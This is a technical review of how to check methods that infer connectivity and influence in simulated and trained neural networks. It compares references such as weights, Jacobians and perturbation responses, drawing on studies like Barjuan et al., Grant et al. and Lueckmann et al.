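In *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity*, Barjuan, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) studied how a network's activity affects the recovery of its wiring. They simulated 512 spiking neurons in 64 modules. Short axons mostly connected neurons within a module or to nearby modules, while longer ones linked distant modules. For each of four average axon lengths, they varied the background noise and the strength of excitation. They then estimated connections with a form of transfer entropy designed for spike trains, and kept links that scored at least one, two or three standard deviations above the mean.

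| Average axon length | Best recall, threshold 1 | Best recall, threshold 3 | Best precision, threshold 1 | Best precision, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 mm | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 1.5 mm | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 3.0 mm | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.48 |

Each value is the best across all levels of noise and excitation, so the recall and precision in a row may come from different simulations. Only about 1% to 4% of possible connections exist in these networks, so a precision of 0.53 is far better than guessing. But even in this best case, almost half the reported links do not correspond to a direct connection.

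The aim was again to recover the wiring, so comparing the estimates with it is appropriate. But that comparison can't show how many of the "false" links reflect real influence through other neurons. Barjuan and colleagues suggest that longer axons lower recall by creating more indirect routes, which make the estimates less specific to direct connections. Stimulating individual neurons in the simulation would show which neurons affect each other without a direct connection.

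Recovery generally worked best between the extremes of the whole network firing together and noise dominating its activity. This pattern was weaker in the most modular networks. The synapses in this model transmit less when the sending neuron has been firing steadily, so influence changes with the regime. A higher score in one regime could therefore mean that transfer entropy detected influence more accurately there, that influence followed the wiring more closely, or both. Barjuan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat inferred effective connectivity as a direct substitute for structure. The same caution applies to using structure as a substitute for influence.

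An earlier simulation supports the second explanation, but only indirectly. In *Role of connectivity anisotropies in the dynamics of cultured neuronal networks*, Houben, Garcia-Ojalvo and Soriano (2025) compared neurons on a flat surface with neurons on a surface whose raised tracks guide the growth of axons. They scored a similar transfer entropy method by the area under the curve, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connected pair above an unconnected one. The area rose from about 0.8 on the flat surface to 0.9 with even low tracks. They suggest that the tracks may have confined indirect effects to neurons on the same track, where direct connections are also more common. If so, the score improved largely because the wiring matched influence more closely.

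### Choosing the reference for a trained network

Anyone with a trained network's file can read its weights directly, so the usual reason to recover them from activity is to test a method before applying it to a brain. If the method is meant to find synapses, the test should use the weights. But if it is meant to predict the effect of stimulating or silencing a neuron, recovering the weights well is not enough, because the prediction also requires the neurons' states and responses.

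Scoring against the weights has a practical advantage in a simple recurrent network, because each weight has one definite value, while influence depends on the state, the lag and the size of the perturbation. But averaging influence over a stated set of states at a stated lag also gives a single reference matrix. The advantage disappears in a gated network, where several weights link each ordered pair of units and a benchmark would have to choose one or combine them. No fixed combination would always work, since the same GRU weights can give influences of opposite sign in different states.

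The choice matters much less in an ungated tanh network whose units stay near rest, because the weights there closely predict one-step influence. If the units also vary by similar amounts, the standardised influences are nearly proportional to the weights too.

Lueckmann and colleagues used influence as their reference. They had a language model write and improve programs that predicted activity in their simulated zebrafish circuit, then compared the best programs with the circuit's true averaged Jacobian and its responses to perturbations. The best program from an unrestricted search predicted familiar activity almost ten times more accurately than standard forecasting methods, but its accuracy fell sharply when the fish saw a new kind of visual motion. The program had largely replaced the input from one group of units to the next with false connections within the receiving group.

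A second search received a description of which connections existed, but not their strengths. Its best program reduced the error in effective connectivity more than 30-fold and the error in the responses to perturbations more than fivefold, compared with the first program. Part of this improvement came directly from the description, which ruled out the false connections within the second group. But the program also recovered the signs and relative strengths of the connections between the groups, which the description did not include. Information about wiring can therefore help a method estimate influence without being used to score the estimates.

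This circuit is partly gated, since swimming slows the rate at which eight of its 36 units update. However, it was built by hand rather than trained, and the study compared forecasting programs rather than measures such as Granger causality or transfer entropy. No published study appears to have tested activity-based estimators on a trained gated network against both its weights and the measured effects of perturbations. It is therefore unknown how often the choice between these two references would change which method scores best in such networks.

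## What should estimates be checked against instead?

Influence in a trained network varies with the state, the lag and the size of the perturbation. Estimates can therefore be checked against several references besides the weights, and a method can score well against one and badly against another.

### The Jacobian at each step

The one-step Jacobian, calculated at every step while the network runs on real inputs, gives the direct influence of each unit on every other unit at that step. It keeps the sign of each influence and requires no estimation. It is a suitable check for methods that also estimate derivatives. *Jacobian Granger Causal Neural Networks for Analysis of Stationary and Nonstationary Data* (Suryadi, Ong and Chew, 2022) trains a neural network to predict the series and uses the network's derivatives to measure influence. The method estimates the lag and sign of each link and,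 with time as an extra input, can also follow links that change.

We cannot judge such a model by its predictions alone, although that would be easier. Accurate predictions do not guarantee accurate derivatives, as *Watch your neighbors* (2026) notes in its review of methods for chaotic systems. If a model's prediction is off by 0.001 × sin(1,000 h), the error never exceeds 0.001, but the derivative can be wrong by as much as 1. Some methods therefore fit a separate small regression around each recorded state, using the way distances between neighbouring states change. This targets the derivative directly but takes a lot of computation and memory. It also works only in directions in which the neighbouring states differ.

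Running a network of 100 units for 10,000 steps produces 100 million Jacobian entries. Most estimation methods return one number per pair of units, so the evaluator has to summarise the Jacobians before comparing them.

### Averages over a dataset

Averaging influence over a dataset can hide it, because influences of opposite sign cancel. In the GRU example from an earlier section, unit j had an influence of −0.20 on unit i when i's activation was 0.9, and 0.70 when it was −0.9. If i is at 0.9 in seven ninths of the data and at −0.9 in the rest, the average influence is zero, although j affects i at every step.

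The root mean square of the influences is 0.37. This shows that j matters, but not whether its influence is positive or negative. Reporting the share of states with a positive influence, here two ninths, restores some of that information.

The signed average is still the right reference for some methods. If unit j varies independently of unit i, a linear regression on both units would also return a coefficient of about zero, and that shouldn't count against it. Transfer entropy takes the target's present activation into account, so it would detect the influence in both states. The root mean square is a fairer reference for it.

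### Longer lags

Multiplying the Jacobians along a run gives the total influence at a longer lag. As before, the evaluator should multiply first and average afterwards. Even then, a few unusual stretches of the run can dominate the average.

Suppose a unit has a weight of 1.6 onto itself, and at each step its slope is independently 1 or 0.3125, with equal probability. Each step then multiplies a small change by 1.6 or 0.5, which averages 1.05. After 50 steps the average influence is 1.05⁵⁰, or about 11. But in a typical run, about half the steps enlarge the change and half shrink it, which leaves (1.6 × 0.5)²⁵, or about 0.004. The average is correct, but most of it comes from rare runs in which the change grows. Reporting the median as well would show how small the influence usually is.

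In a single run of a chaotic network, the product also keeps growing after the real difference has levelled off, so it is a usable reference only at short lags.

### Perturb and record

An evaluator can instead perturb a unit by a definite amount and record the difference, which captures the curvature that a derivative misses.

In a chaotic network, this reference stops being useful at long lags. Once the perturbed and unperturbed runs have drifted apart, they differ about as much as two unrelated runs, whichever unit the evaluator changed, so a reference matrix at that lag would show roughly the same influence for every sender. The evaluator has to use shorter lags or average the signed differences over a great many runs.

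A perturbation can also put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this is hard to avoid when copying a unit's activation from one run into another. Suppose the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first unit's value from (1, 0) with the second unit's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Unless the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, some swap will lead outside them. Filling such a box would require each unit to vary over its full range regardless of the other units' values, which is rarely true of a trained network.

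Grant and colleagues also built a small example in which leaving the natural states produces a misleading result. Four units feed three ReLU units, and the input belongs to class A if the outputs of those three add up to a positive number. Each class, A and B, has two natural states. To turn a B state into an A state, they add the average A state minus the average B state.

| State of the four input units | ReLU unit 1 | ReLU unit 2 | ReLU unit 3 | Total |
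|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B, first case | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, second case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered states produce the intended answer, but in the first, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive in every natural state. An evaluator who recorded this response would add an influence on unit 3 to the reference, and an estimator working from ordinary activity would be penalized for missing it.

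Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and an extra signal from elsewhere in the network. In the first altered state, the network chooses C once that signal exceeds 0.75. By the same equations, the natural states require more than 1.25. A test with a weak extra signal would therefore miss this side effect.

Small perturbations are much safer. They may still move the network outside the set of natural states, but a ReLU unit well below its threshold stays off. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments on language models multiply activations by up to 15, so the size of the perturbation matters in practice.

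Moving a network out of its natural states is sometimes harmless. If two units have weights of 1 and −1 into the same receiver, adding the same amount to both leaves the receiver's input unchanged. Such a change is harmless to a claim about the whole layer, but not to one about how much either unit contributes, which is what references for unit-to-unit influence are meant to measure.

### Keeping to states the network can reach

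One remedy is to move the altered state back towards the natural ones. In the example above, Grant and colleagues replace it with the nearest weighted average of the natural A states. Unit 3 then switches off and the total falls to zero. They take this as confirmation that the original effect depended on an unnatural state. But an average of reachable states may itself be unreachable. The replacement lies halfway between the two A states, and the network does not classify that midpoint as A either.

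They also trained interventions with a penalty for moving away from natural states. On artificial data, the penalty cut the distance between the altered and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still had the intended effect more than 99% of the time. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out hidden pathways like the one through unit 3.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) suppresses a group of neurons in a small feedforward network by gradually changing the input rather than setting activations directly. At each point, Bleher looks for the smallest input change that lowers the group's active neurons at equal rates, and the network's own equations determine how the other neurons respond. If another neuron's activation shifts by more than a set margin across the inputs, Bleher records a link from the group to that neuron. The links form a directed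 simplicial complex, which is like a graph but can also include links from several neurons jointly.

Bleher makes this restriction because ordinary interventions on individual neurons reveal links to all the neurons downstream, and so merely reproduce the architecture. The ICNS Hamburg seminar abstract *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks* reports a similar problem in a sparse recurrent network, where every node could influence other nodes, so knowing only that an influence existed was not useful. This is a good argument against a reference that records only whether each influence exists, but a weaker one against a reference that records its size in stated conditions, because the architecture does not determine those sizes.

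Changing the input also changes what the links mean. Bleher built a network by hand to sort points into the four quadrants of a plane. Its earliest links, which need the least suppression to appear, connect a second-layer neuron with two first-layer neurons in both directions. Signals in this network only run forward, so the backward links cannot represent influence. Only 40% of the network's links run from a neuron to one it feeds directly.

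The four-unit network from the first section shows why this happens. Units 2 and 3 both copy unit 1. Changing the input can lower unit 2 only by lowering unit 1, which also lowers unit 3. The method would therefore link unit 2 to unit 3, although neither affects the other. Such links may help with Bleher's aim of finding neurons that jointly represent a feature, but a reference for influence has to exclude them as false.

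The restriction to "reachable" states is also loose here, because it includes every state that any input could produce, even inputs that never occur in the data. A large complex does not show that training created the structure, either. Five of the twelve complexes from untrained networks of one design were larger than the trained network's complex for the same quadrant.

To measure influence, it seems better to keep perturbing units directly, but to make small changes starting from recorded states and discard any change that takes the network far from the other recorded states.

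### Scoring against perturbations of a random network

*Mapping effective connectivity by virtually perturbing a surrogate brain* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses perturbation both to estimate influence and to check the estimates. Its method, Neural Perturbational Inference, trains an artificial network to predict the next sample of brain activity from the previous three, then uses the network as a surrogate for the brain. The method raises one region's signal in the surrogate by half a standard deviation, records the change in the predictions for all the other regions, and averages this change over all the recorded states.

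They first tested the method on a recurrent tanh network with random weights and added noise. At every simulation step, each unit moved a hundredth of the way towards its new target value, and they gave the method only every hundredth step. To find the true influence, they added 1 to one unit of the original network and measured the difference at the next sample. The method's estimates correlated with these measured differences at 0.95, much more strongly than estimates from Granger causality did.

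This reference measures total influence, because a signal can cross many connections between samples. If every slope were 1, the true influence would be approximately

e^(W − I) ≈ 0.37 × (I + W + W²/2 + W³/6 + ⋯)

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. W contributes the direct connections, W² the paths through one other unit, and so on. Luo and colleagues attribute the difference between influence and weights to nonlinearity and noise, but the gap between samples would create a difference even without either.

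That difference would be modest in a large network with these random weights. For pairs of different units, the matrix above correlates with W at about 0.88. The test uses the right kind of reference, but in this network the weights themselves might have scored nearly as well. It therefore gives little evidence about networks where saturation or gates make influence differ substantially from the weights. Correlation also ignores overall scale, so halving every estimate would not have changed the score of 0.95.

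For a public set of simulated brain scans, Luo and colleagues had no true effective connectivity values to check against, so they used the wiring instead. They scored each method on how well it told connected pairs from unconnected ones, and theirs was nearly perfect. This result measures how well the method recovers connections, so it does not confirm their first result. The simulated neural activity followed a linear equation, so anyone with its exact coupling strengths could have calculated the influences at any lag.

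In a third test, on a simulated brain of 66 regions, they did use perturbation as the reference. They changed the current into a region and measured the scanner signal four samples later, because blood flow responds slowly. Their method's estimates agreed with this reference better than those from Granger causality did. However, the reference is not quite the same as the quantity in the method's general definition, under which they would perturb the scanner signal itself and read the next sample.

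Luo and colleagues also compared estimates from 800 people's brain scans with responses to electrical stimulation in 613 epilepsy patients. The correlation was 0.33, versus 0.20 for ordinary functional connectivity. The people, signals and time scales differed, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect method. Still, 0.33 is a more realistic guide than 0.95 to how well the method currently predicts responses to stimulation in a real brain.

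### The simulated zebrafish

Lueckmann and colleagues could better compare prediction with influence because they could differentiate and perturb their simulated 36-unit circuit. The table compares the best program from their unrestricted search with the best from the search that received a description of the connections.

| Error | Unrestricted search | Search with the description |
|---|---|---|
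| Predictions, familiar visual motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Predictions, new visual motion | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Averaged one-step Jacobian | 8.33 | 0.26 |
| Responses to perturbation, at rest | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Responses to perturbation, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 |

On familiar motion, both programs predict so accurately that the difference between them hardly matters. But the Jacobian error, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries, shows that the unrestricted program had the wrong influences. A correct model can even predict worse than a crude guess. When Lueckmann and colleagues removed the sensory input from the real circuit's equations, those equations forecast worse than repeating the last recorded activity.

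The description given to the second search included a map of connections, which groups of units depend on their own past, which visual signal drives each input unit, and the fact that swimming changes how fast those units update. The more than 30-fold improvement in the Jacobian is therefore evidence for the combined effect of all this information.

The averaged Jacobian itself deserves more scrutiny, because within each of the 11 probe states, all the units have the same value. One unit in the circuit's middle layer receives weights of −0.8, 1, 1, 0, 0.8, 1, −1 and −2 from the eight input units. These weights add up to zero, so the unit's weighted sum is zero whenever all eight inputs are equal. Its slope is therefore the same in all 11 probe states, and averaging over them doesn't change it. In other states, the weighted sum could lie anywhere between −3.8 and 3.8.

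The probe states may also be an unfair test of the unrestricted program. It learned from natural activity, so its derivatives when all the units are equal may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary states. The perturbation tests have a similar weakness, since they start with either one unit fully active and the rest silent, or every unit fully active. The failure on new visual motion is better evidence that the program had learned the wrong mechanism, because the circuit does enter the states that such motion produces.

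Among the 50 best unrestricted programs, the median error on new motion was 0.008, about 17 times lower than the error of the program that best predicted familiar motion. Their median Jacobian error was 7.58, not much lower than that program's 8.33. Either the programs had similarly wrong influences but differed in how well they predicted new motion, or their influences differed in ways that the measurements at the probe states missed. Averaging the Jacobians over some of the 400,000 recorded samples would help decide between these explanations.

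Another problem is the order of calculation. At each step, the circuit recomputes its 24 middle units from the input units, then uses the new values to update its four command units. If someone changes a middle unit's activation at time t, the circuit overwrites the changed value before using it. All 24 middle units therefore have zero influence in the reference, although every signal from the input units to the command units passes through them.

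To measure a middle unit's influence, one would have to change it within the step, after the circuit computes it and before the command units use it. The immediate effect would be tiny, because a command unit moves only 0.05% of the way towards its target in one step. Holding the change for 256 steps would move the command unit about 12% of the way. Many trained networks also compute several layers within one time step, so anyone evaluating them has to choose where within the step to intervene.

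### Changing one unit at a time

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) argue in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* that changing every unit separately can still give misleading results. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. They then silenced each neuron and cut each connection, one at a time.

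Silencing neuron 0, which removes all 11 of its connections, made little difference to the score, so neuron 0 would look unimportant in a list of single-neuron effects. But cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single change.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's alternative is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among contributors. They remove the neurons one at a time in a random order, record how much the score drops with each removal, and average each neuron's drops over many orders. Suppose a unit switches on if either of two senders is active. Removing only one sender has no effect, so single removals give both a value of zero. Removing the second sender switches the unit off, and each sender is second in half of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of one half. With 1,000 random orders, Fakhar and Hilgetag found that neuron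 0 was the most influential, mainly because of its connection to itself.

The objection is strong for large changes but does not apply to very small ones. In a smooth network, their combined effect is the sum of their separate effects, so testing combinations gives no new information. Shapley values also worsen the problem of unnatural states, because many of the combinations silence much of the network at once. Fakhar and Hilgetag measured each neuron's contribution to a game score, not its influence on another neuron. For unit-to-unit influence, Erramilli's approach of testing pairs as well as single units is a reasonable compromise, because a network of 100 units has 4,950 pairs but about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

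### A checking procedure

These problems suggest making the following choices before scoring any method:

1. State the lag. If the network computes several layers within a step, also state where in the step the perturbation occurs.
2. Choose direct or total influence. Beyond lag one, a simple recurrent network has only total influence to measure.
3. Choose the inputs. Start from states recorded on data like those the network will meet in use, and report how much each influence varies between states, including how often its sign changes.
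4. Choose the perturbation size. A tenth of the unit's standard deviation, both up and down, is a sensible start. Repeat with half that size. If the response per unit of perturbation changes noticeably, report both. Check that the perturbed states stay close to recorded ones.
5. Choose the scale. Give raw influences with the units' standard deviations, or standardised influences if the method does not depend on the units' scale.
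6. Match the reference to the quantity that the method is designed to estimate.

This takes little computation for a small network. With a GRU of 100 units, a lag of five, 1,000 starting states and changes in both directions, it requires a million network steps, or about 30 billion multiplications by the recurrent weights. An ordinary computer can do that in under a minute.

A unit's effect on itself needs to be scored separately from its effects on other units, because self-effects can dominate a correlation when units retain some of their activation. In a large random network like Luo and colleagues', with every slope equal to 1, an estimate that included only this retention, and no effects between units, would still correlate with the full influence matrix at about 0.66.

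The table lists suitable references for the main kinds of method.

| Method | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Linear regression on all units one step earlier | Signed average of the one-step Jacobian |
| Linear regression on all units τ steps earlier | Signed average of the Jacobian products at lag τ |
| Derivatives of a model that takes several past steps, as in Suryadi and colleagues | Direct influence at each lag |
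| Perturbation of a surrogate, as in Luo and colleagues | The same perturbation of the original network, from the same states |
| Granger causality or transfer entropy | Root mean square of the standardised influence, comparing ranks only |
| A method for finding physical connections | The weights |

Granger causality and transfer entropy need a second reference because neither is designed to estimate influence. For a network with noise, the evaluator can also compare the estimates with values calculated from a very long run. If an estimate is far from the long-run value, the method needs more data or a better model. More data will not help if the estimate matches that value but not the influence.
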